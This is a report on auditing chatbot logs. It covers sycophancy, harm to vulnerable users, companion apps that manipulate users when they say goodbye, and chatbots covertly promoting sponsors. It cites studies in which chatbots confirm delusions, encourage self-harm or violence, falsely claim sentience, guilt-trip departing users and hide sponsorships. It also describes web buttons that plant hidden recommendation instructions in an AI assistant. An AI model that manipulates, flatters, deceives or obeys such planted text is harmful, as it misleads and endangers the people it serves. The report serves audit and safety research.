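Many users have reasons for valuing validation. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and concluded that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, one Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and OpenAI's chief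 executive soon said the company would bring the model back. Such users know how they felt after a conversation and whether they had anyone else to talk to, but an auditor often can't learn either from the log.

However, their approval doesn't prove that the chatbot helped them. Participants in the experiments also preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. Some users on the Reddit forum described becoming dependent on ChatGPT's validation. They thought isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk. These are largely the same groups that seek this validation for support.

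Some of what people miss may be warmth rather than agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately in one experiment and found that a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot could therefore keep a friendly tone while giving a franker opinion.

Reassurance can also be accurate. If a woman asks whether her partner's violence was her fault, the chatbot should tell her it wasn't, and a judge that marked this as sycophantic would be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that one default personality can't suit everyone, which is a good reason to let people choose how warm their chatbot is. An auditor could then check whether the chatbot still points out mistakes to people who choose the warmest setting.

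## What do logs show about the treatment of vulnerable users?

Logs show that many people in distress use chatbots and that some receive harmful replies. The logs don't yet show exploitation, because none of the main published audits has compared how a chatbot treats vulnerable users with how it treats others who make similar requests.

To establish exploitation, an auditor has to show that vulnerable people use the chatbot, that it treats them worse than other users in similar situations, and that this harms them. Suppose a widow tries to cancel her subscription and the chatbot tells her that her leaving would hurt. If it tells everyone who cancels the same thing, it is manipulative but hasn't singled her out. If she cancels anyway and doesn't think about it again, the attempt has done her little harm.

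A chatbot can treat all users the same way and still harm some more than others. If it guilt-trips every customer who tries to leave, this may work mainly on lonely ones, and the company would then profit from their loneliness even though the chatbot never detected it. An auditor should report this separately from targeting, because the remedy is different. The company would have to stop the guilt trips for all users, whereas a chatbot that targets lonely people has probably learned to do so in training.

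A log is sometimes the only record of a person's distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how ill she was. Months later, the friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had confided in ChatGPT in the role of a therapist called Harry. The log established that she was vulnerable, but one person's log can't show whether ChatGPT treated her worse than it treated other users, or whether different replies would have saved her.

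### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways that conversations with Claude might lead people away from their own judgement. Suppose a woman describes an argument with her husband. Claude may distort her beliefs if it confirms that he is having an affair. It may distort her value judgements if she asks whether she is a bad wife and accepts its verdict. It may distort her actions if it writes a message ending the marriage and she sends it unchanged.

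The researchers rated the potential for each kind of distortion, along with the user's vulnerability, in about 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
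| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

The rate of severely distorted beliefs was 0.076%, the figure used as an example in earlier sections. Severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and immediate threats to safety, was about four times as common. Moderate or severe vulnerability appeared in 31,222 conversations, about 2% of the sample. These users' most common difficulties were isolation or trouble in relationships, followed by mental illness and trauma. Most had some support from other people, but it was incomplete. For example, a user might have a therapist but hide symptoms from them.

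The study therefore leaves little doubt that vulnerable people use Claude, but it can't show how many do, because one person in crisis may start several conversations in a day.

Potential for distortion was concentrated in personal subjects. The rate of moderate or severe potential was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart of the same data). The next highest rates were for health and for society and culture, at about 5% each.

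### Does Claude treat vulnerable users worse?

The potential for distortion rose with the user's vulnerability, as did the share of risky conversations in which the user seemed to have acted on a distortion. No other large audit has come as close to showing that chatbots treat vulnerable users worse, but the association has several other possible explanations.

Vulnerable people may ask about riskier subjects more often. Suppose Claude shows moderate or severe potential in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others, whoever is asking. If half of vulnerable users' conversations are about relationships, compared with 5% of other people's, the rates will be 4.5% for vulnerable users and 1.35% for the rest. The rate for vulnerable users would be more than three times as high, even though Claude treated everyone who raised the same subject alike. Sharma and colleagues compared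 conversations by level of vulnerability alone, so their comparison can't rule out this explanation.

The rubric also counts some user behaviour as potential for distortion. A conversation receives a severe rating for value judgements if the user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude, and a severe rating for actions if the user hands over many decisions. People in crisis probably do this more than others. The scale for beliefs is better evidence of how Claude treats people because it mostly describes what Claude does, such as confirming a delusion.

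The same judge rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same conversation, so reading about a bereavement may lead it to rate the reply that follows more harshly. Longer conversations also give users more time to reveal a crisis and Claude more time to make a mistake, so length alone could produce some of the association between the two ratings.

Anthropic adds that Claude wasn't pushing these users in any particular direction. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. This is evidence against a hidden aim, but a user's request doesn't always excuse the harm that comes from fulfilling it, especially when the user's judgment is impaired.

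### Beliefs escalate, but requests for advice mostly don't

Users' beliefs usually became more distorted as a conversation went on. In one group of conversations rated severe, users began with a suspicion and ended with an elaborate account of being stalked by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. They kept asking questions such as "am I crazy?", and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Claude mostly validated what users already thought, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what an absent person was feeling, and seldom invented the false belief itself.

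Distortion of value judgements and actions was more often stable. A man who asks whether his girlfriend is manipulative may ask again after each quarrel and get a similar answer, without building a larger theory about her. Someone who wants a script for a text message returns for the next one. In some conversations, Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. But a substantial minority of the conversations about actions escalated, with users handing Claude increasingly important decisions.

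These findings are less exact than the prevalence figures. To protect privacy, the researchers used an algorithm to group similar conversations, a language model to summarise each group, and Claude to classify the summaries. The results for beliefs come from 132 summaries covering 7,200 conversations. If a summary described escalation, every conversation in the group counted as escalating, including any that didn't.

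The difference is still useful to an auditor, because a safeguard that detects escalation would probably flag the stalking conversations but would miss a person who asks Claude to make every decision from the first message.

### What it cost people, and what they thought of it

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the conversation that a person had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values, which they call actualised disempowerment. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of such actions in 0.018%. Some users had cut off relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved home because of beliefs that Claude had validated. Others had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

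The researchers think these rates are probably minimums, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. This is plausible, but it assumes that the judge raised few false alarms. The 0.048% rate amounts to about 720 conversations, out of about 7,200 with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. If the judge wrongly flagged actualised harm in 5% of those 7,200, half of the 720 cases would be false alarms. Users' own accounts may also be misleading, and Anthropic describes the evidence as reasonable but unconfirmed.

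No actualised distortion of value judgements turned up in the sample, but such distortion would be hard to see in a log because a person whose values have shifted may not notice anything wrong.

Users' ratings reflected harm only when users recognised it. People generally gave risky conversations more thumbs-up than average, but they gave fewer than average when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Those who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on complaints would therefore probably miss a user who had come to believe that his neighbours were spying on him, even though it would hear from one who regretted sending a text message.

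Training on such ratings could make a model distort people's judgement more often. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies made little difference to how common disempowering replies were, so it was neither pushing Claude towards them nor protecting users from them.

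### A rise with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues examined a year of rated conversations and found that risky ones became more common, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise was spread over several months, so the release of the new models can't fully explain it.

A change in topics can't fully explain the increase either. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate of risky conversations also rose within them. Signs of vulnerability increased too, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or because more vulnerable people had begun to rate their conversations.

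Better models could by themselves raise the share of rated conversations that are risky. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model halves the complaints about code and nothing else changes, 50 of the remaining 800 conversations are risky. The rate rises from 5% to 6.25%, although no user is treated worse.

The trend is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that Claude's treatment of vulnerable people got worse. An auditor could test this by having the older and newer models continue the same stored conversations.

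### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, together with measurements of an update to GPT-5:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
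| Good responses in automated tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% doesn't show how many people express suicidal intent over a year. The yearly figure would also be 0.15% if the same people did so every week, but nearly 8% of a stable user population if different people did so each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time, but it gives only the weekly figure.

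The estimates are good evidence that vulnerable people use ChatGPT, though OpenAI itself has reservations about its estimates of rare behaviour. The falls in poor responses are evidence about how users are treated, but they compare one model with another, not vulnerable users with everyone else. As with its other relative figures, OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate in live traffic. OpenAI counted a response as poor if it did not "fully comply" with the company's standards, so a poor response could be anything from one that left out a helpline number to one that encouraged self-harm.

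Estimates of how much ChatGPT improved vary with the method of measurement. For emotional reliance, the share of poor responses in automated tests fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% drop, but clinicians found a 42% drop. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the automated tests used GPT-5's August version as the baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o. The conversations may also have differed. But clinicians found less improvement than the automated tests did in all three areas, so the automated figures alone would be a poor basis for judging how much better distressed people now fare.

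No newer estimate of how many users are vulnerable seems to have replaced these. In August 2026, NPR still cited the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent. There are newer tests of how ChatGPT responds, however. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Two outside groups also found newer models safer, according to the article. These results suggest progress in tests, but tests with simulated users can't show what happened to actual users.

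The same article links at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though it notes that other AI models were implicated in some of the cases. People had also filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Digital Trends points out that the association alone doesn't establish that ChatGPT contributed to these harms.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

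*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines harm to users through 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The logs came from 19 participants. They, or in some cases their families, reported that the chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some had damaged their careers or relationships, and one had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had already confirmed some of the events the logs describe.

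The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, by the study's broad definition. This figure is an average of the participants' individual rates, so the most talkative participants don't dominate it. An early version of the paper, from March 2026, gives "more than 70%" in one place and "more than 80%" in another. The researchers' later project page gives only the lower figure, so that one is safer to cite.

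The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. All 19 participants in the study treated the chatbot as conscious at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a participant expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. Several participants devised rituals or coded messages to preserve their chatbot from one conversation to the next, and some feared that its maker would erase it.

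The chatbot responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. In the three messages after each of the 69 confirmed expressions of such thoughts, it acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases).

The chatbot responded worse to the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging or assisting it in 33.3%. One man believed an AI company had killed his artificial girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge with her at his side.

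The March version also gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% in some places and 17% in another. The project page uses 33.3%, and the 17% is probably a mistake, since it nearly matches the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. But even 33.3% may be too high, because it relies mostly on the model judge, whose flags for help with violence were correct in only three of ten checks. If the same share were correct here, the true rate would be about 10%, although the judge may be more accurate when a user has just made a threat.

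None of these percentages describes chatbot users in general, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and had no count of other users. The logs of these 19 people would be the same whether they were the only ones harmed among 10,000 users or among 10 million, but the risk to a user would be a thousand times higher in the first case.

The study also can't show that sycophancy made harm more likely, because it has no logs from similar people who came to no harm. If their chatbots were just as sycophantic, we could infer little from the 70% about who gets hurt. The study doesn't include diagnoses or medical records either, so it can't establish which participants were vulnerable before the conversations began and which became vulnerable during them. It provides strong evidence that some people suffered serious harm, and of what chatbots wrote to them, but no evidence that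 the chatbots treated them worse than other users.

### Romantic talk and longer conversations

The same study found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that didn't, allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, conversations continued for over 50% longer. Companies that earn more when people stay longer may therefore have a motive for exploitation.

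The chatbot's affection may not be what made conversations longer. A person who is falling in love with a chatbot will write romantic messages and keep talking, even if the chatbot's affection has no effect. Romantic interest from the user also predicted longer conversations, as one would expect if the user's feelings were responsible. Some participants may also have been more romantic and more talkative than others throughout.

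An experiment could separate these explanations. For a random half of consenting adults, a company could change the chatbot's replies to romantic messages so that the chatbot remained friendly but didn't profess love. If those users' conversations became shorter, the professions of love had been prolonging them. Shorter conversations aren't necessarily better for users, so the researchers would also need to ask participants some weeks later how they were doing.

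### When companion-app users say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. It first uses real logs to check that people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate exceeded 50% in the longest conversations, so the most intensive users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

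The researchers then tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user and the researchers supplied the goodbye. The replies did come from the commercial apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or pretending to hold them back by force. They found manipulation in these shares of the replies:

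| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Friends often say this out of politeness, so a stricter rubric would produce a lower figure. About 13% of the manipulative replies used physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user by the arm, which is harder to defend. Flourish, which had no paid extras or advertising at the time, shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

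De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after the plain farewell, 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 42 seconds when it begged them not to leave, saying it existed only for them.

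Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement after a chatbot's manipulative farewell better than enjoyment did. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people replied to such a farewell, about three-quarters of them said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had pretended to restrain them.

These experiments show that several apps used manipulative replies and that such replies can delay people, but not that the apps singled out vulnerable users. The manipulation appeared after only four exchanges of casual conversation, before the apps had much information about the user, so it was probably their normal behaviour. The measured delay was also short, at little more than a minute, though this may understate the effect on people who depend on a companion. Begging had a weak effect on people who had known the character for a quarter of an hour, but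 it could be much more powerful with someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

### A comparison that would test for exploitation

An auditor with access to a companion app's logs could test whether the chatbot puts more pressure on lonely users when they say they want to cancel. The auditor would find the messages in which users say this, then identify which users are lonely from their earlier conversations or from a questionnaire they had agreed to answer. The auditor shouldn't use the conversation about cancelling to judge loneliness, because a chatbot that responds by drawing out confidences would make users look lonelier and could put some of them in the wrong group for the comparison.

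The auditor would then pair each lonely user with another user who made a similar request. Both should have used the same model version, character and language in the same week, and been talking to the chatbot for about the same length of time. If possible, they should also have similar histories with the app. The auditor should match only on what came before the chatbot's reply. Matching on how long people stayed afterwards would hide some of the harm, because a successful guilt trip makes people stay.

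Next, a judge would label the chatbot's replies without knowing which user was lonely. This works for a guilt trip, which a judge can recognise from the reply alone. It works less well when a reply is harmful only because of the user's condition, such as congratulating someone with psychosis on stopping medication. In those cases the judge needs the context, and clinicians could first write down what an acceptable reply to each person would contain.

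Suppose 2,000 pairs produce these results:

| | Other user pressured | Other user not pressured |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely user pressured | 20 pairs | 100 pairs |
| Lonely user not pressured | 60 pairs | 1,820 pairs |

The chatbot pressured 6% of lonely users and 4% of the others. Only the 160 pairs in which it treated the two people differently provide evidence of a difference. If b and c are the numbers of pairs in which it pressured only the lonely user or only the other user, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is:

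√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Large companies should have enough data to study other kinds of vulnerability and request. Anthropic's one-week sample alone contained more than 31,000 conversations with moderately or severely vulnerable users.

Lonely people might still word their requests differently in ways the matching missed. To check, the auditor could write two versions of each request, identical except that one includes a sentence such as "I have nobody else to talk to", and send both to the app many times. If the app applied more pressure in response to the version with that sentence, the sentence must have caused the difference. The experiment on susceptible simulated users used a similar pair of openings to show that a model can learn to target people.

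To measure the cost to lonely users, the company could remove the pressure for a randomly chosen half of the users who try to cancel. If lonely users in that half cancelled more often than those in the other half, the pressure had been keeping some of them as customers. The company could then calculate how much more the lonely users in the other half paid, and ask both groups a few months later whether they were glad they had stayed or left.

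## Could logs reveal a chatbot that covertly promotes someone's aims?

Logs could reveal that a chatbot keeps steering people in one direction, but they would rarely show whether anyone intended this, or who. No published log audit has found a chatbot promoting a deliberately hidden aim. The known cases were discovered in other ways, and most measurements come from experiments in which the researchers supplied the aim.

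### Where a hidden aim could come from

The company that develops a model could train it to favour the company's own products or to keep people talking. In the logs, the chatbot would rank its maker's products above rivals' or make users feel guilty for leaving. DarkBench, the public test of manipulative replies, covers similar behaviour. On prompts meant to provoke brand bias, Kran and colleagues found it in an average of 29% of replies, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Their "user retention" category, which averaged 77%, covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, so it doesn't measure how chatbots respond to a goodbye.

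Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but replies alone can't show that the bias was intended. GPT-4 may have ranked OpenAI's models first because people praised them in its training text. The measured bias also depends on which model grades the replies, because Gemini, one of the three graders, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in replies from its own model family.

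A business that builds a service on somebody else's model can put an aim in the system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with an imaginary flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested that the model prioritise airlines that paid a commission. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test, mostly on open-source models, and came within four percentage points of the original central estimate. It also found that users could avoid the sponsored recommendations by adding a short request for a table.

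Auditors could look for the behaviours that Wu and colleagues found in their other tests. Some models left out an unfavourable price, recommended a paid service for a problem they could solve themselves, or offered a sponsored flight to someone who had already chosen another. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time. The models rarely lied about the flights, so an auditor who only checked facts would miss most of these behaviours.

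Outsiders can also plant an aim. Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicks the button, their AI assistant gets a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified over 50 such prompts from 31 companies, though this count doesn't show how often they changed a recommendation. Because the instruction is part of the prompt, a log may contain it word for word.

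Finally, a model can learn to push people without anyone intending it, as when the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to talk users out of booking tickets. The wording of a reply may be the same whatever the source, so an auditor can learn more from where and when the lean appears:

| Source | Likely pattern in the logs | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The same lean in many services built on the model | Training data, reward signals |
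| Business using the model | A lean in that business's service only | System prompt, advertising contracts |
| Insider | A sudden change with no new model version | History of changes to the system prompt |
| Outsider | A lean in the chats of some users only | Those users' saved memories |
| Training, with no one intending it | A lean towards whatever is popular or wins approval | Training data, ratings, tests of earlier versions |

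### Grok in May 2025

The best-known real case involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the usual review, according to xAI's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

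People could notice this without an audit because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African farming, every reply would have been on topic and the promotion would have been harder to recognise. In the actual case, an auditor could have counted how often Grok raised a political subject that the user hadn't mentioned. A jump in that count within an hour, with no change of model version, would probably have come from a change in the instructions rather than the training.

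Grok's replies couldn't show who was responsible, because they would have been the same if xAI's managers had approved the change. xAI didn't name the employee it blamed or explain how they had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok told people that it had been instructed to accept claims of white genocide as real. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent such an account, as ChatGPT did when it falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation.

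The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. IT-Online reported that, after the May incident, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. Outsiders can then compare Grok's replies with its instructions, if the published prompt is the one in use.

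### Measuring the direction of advice

The simplest way to look for a subtler push is to collect many similar requests and count which way the answers point. To investigate the chatbot that recommended a paid budgeting app to a student, an auditor would:

1. Define the request narrowly, for example as someone asking for a budgeting app without naming one, and write down in advance which app is under suspicion.
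2. Draw a random sample of such requests from the logs.
3. Have a judge record which app the chatbot recommended, which others it mentioned, and what it told the user about their prices and drawbacks.
4. Compare the share of answers favouring the suspected app with a baseline, such as an earlier version of the chatbot or a panel of independent reviewers.

The third step can reveal selective omission. A single answer can't prove it, because every answer leaves something out. The auditor could list the main drawbacks of each app beforehand. If the chatbot mentions the free app's drawbacks in 60% of answers that discuss it, and the paid app's drawbacks in 20% of those that discuss the paid app, it is favouring the paid app even if everything it tells users is true.

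This method assumes that the requests are alike and that the baseline is fair. A fair baseline is hard to find, because models favour some brands even when nobody has paid for it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same product page ranked lower when an invented brand name replaced the real one. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT strongly favoured the United States, and suggests the mix of training data as one likely cause. Favouring a famous brand is therefore weak evidence of a hidden deal. It is more suspicious when a chatbot favours an obscure brand, though that brand's product may simply be better.

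The auditor can reduce this ambiguity by looking at requests where the options clearly differ. In *Incumbent Advantage*'s (2026) experiments, well-known brands were chosen almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but they lost this advantage when quality differed at all. If a chatbot keeps recommending one app to people whose stated needs plainly suit another, familiarity is a less convincing explanation.

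Another innocent cause is the material a chatbot finds when it searches the web. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) point out that the sources available to a chatbot depend on its maker's deals with publishers. A chatbot could favour an app because a newspaper with such a deal reviewed it well, even if the chatbot's maker had no commercial relationship with the app.

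### Comparing matched groups

An auditor can compare users who should be exposed to a suspected influence with users who should not, which avoids having to decide what a fair answer would be. This method suits advertising. OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, and promises that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the ads reached 31 European markets in August. The ads may appear below answers for people on the Free and Go plans, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). CIPPIC lists Plus and Pro among the plans without them.

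To check OpenAI's promise, an auditor could choose an advertiser and find out when its campaign began. The next step would be to collect requests for that kind of product from before and after that date, on plans with and without ads. The auditor would match users on what they asked, their country and language, and the model version, then have a judge label the recommendations without knowing which group each came from. Suppose the advertiser's product appears as the main recommendation at these rates:

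| | Before the campaign | During the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with ads | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Plans without ads | 28% | 33% | +5 points |

Recommendations rose 6 points in the first row, but they rose almost as much for people who saw no ads, perhaps because the product had received good reviews. The ads therefore account for about 1 point, though an auditor who looked only at the first row might attribute all 6 to the campaign.

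The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. It would also miss an advertiser's influence on everyone's answers, because both rows would rise together. The auditor would need a baseline from outside the company, such as another chatbot's recommendations over the same months.

A difference between groups may also reflect sensible personalisation. In the flight-booking test, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. A human travel agent might also suggest a more expensive flight to a wealthier customer if it had a better schedule. The test ruled out that explanation by making price the main difference between the flights, but requests in real logs will seldom offer such a simple comparison. Comparing users with similar incomes, where they have mentioned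 them, would remove the difference due to personalisation but could also hide covert promotion aimed at wealthy users.

### Replaying requests through another model

The third method compares each logged answer with the answer a different model gives to the same request:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of requests, keeping the conversation that preceded each one.
2. A reference model, which shouldn't have the suspected aim, answers each request several times.
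3. The deployed chatbot also answers each request again, to show how much its answers vary by chance.
4. A judge records what each answer favours without knowing which model wrote it.

What an auditor can find depends on which model they compare the chatbot with. To test the effect of a business's instructions, they can use the same model without the system prompt. To see the effect of recent training, they can use an earlier version. A model from another company is best for detecting favouritism towards the developer, but two companies' models also differ for many innocent reasons.

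For example, suppose a chatbot recommended the paid budgeting app in 62% of logged answers and recommends it in 61% of new ones. Without the system prompt, the same model recommends it in 50%. Because the first two figures are so close, chance and the passage of time probably explain little of the drop to 50%, and the system prompt is the likely cause. If training had made the model favor the app, removing the prompt would have made little difference, and the auditor would need to try another reference.

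Real answers can be much less stable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 real requests for product advice from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and sent each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of requests, depending on the service, whether the answer called some product "the best" changed between repeats. An auditor who replayed each request only once could mistake this variation for a difference between models.

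The researchers also sent each request to ChatGPT's app and then, a fraction of a second later, to the API. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their displayed websites. The app didn't reveal which model it was using, so different models may explain part of the gap. An outside auditor who replays requests through the API may therefore find differences that have nothing to do with a hidden aim. The company could avoid much of this problem by replaying requests inside the product with the original search results and the user's memory settings, if it has kept them.

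### How many conversations are enough?

The sample size an auditor needs depends partly on power, which is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Auditors often aim for 80%. They also commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare a rate of p₁ in one group with p₂ in another, the auditor needs roughly this many conversations in each:

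n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If a chatbot normally recommends one of two options half the time, the formula gives these results:

| Change in the chatbot | Rates compared | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of 2 points for everyone | 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
| A rise of 20 points for 1% of users, with all users included | 50% and 50.2% | 980,000 |
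| The same rise, with only those users included | 50% and 70% | 90 |

Averaged over all users, the 20-point push is only 0.2 points, but an auditor who knows which users to examine can detect it easily. As with the Wilson interval, each conversation should come from a different user.

Identifying the targeted users may be hard. If only one in ten of the users the auditor selects is really a target, the average rise in the selected group falls from 20 points to 2, and the auditor again needs 9,800 conversations. The auditor could instead test many possible groups. Testing 100 separate groups, with the 5% false-alarm rate divided equally among them, would raise the number of conversations needed per comparison only from 90 to about 215. But the search will fail if the targeted users aren't one of the 100 groups, for instance because the auditor never thought to record the trait they share.

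The conversations must also be relevant. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an estimate that product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. At that rate, an auditor would have to search about 490,000 conversations for each group to find 9,800 with such recommendations, and many more to find enough about budgeting apps.

A push strong enough to be worth paying for may be easier to find. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book, after secretly designating a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The results depended on how the system promoted those books:

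| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figure counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Hiding the push made it about a third less effective but harder for people to recognise, so an auditor couldn't rely on complaints to find it. However, by the formula above, about 180 conversations per group would be enough to distinguish the secretive chatbot from the neutral one by comparing what people chose.

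This calculation assumes the auditor has the list of sponsored books. Without it, the auditor could not tell a randomly chosen fifth of a catalogue from any other fifth. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

### Political bias and values in real conversations

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates, from a sample of live traffic, that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The judge model, GPT-5 thinking, checked for five kinds of bias: presenting a political opinion as ChatGPT's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing a political question without good reason.

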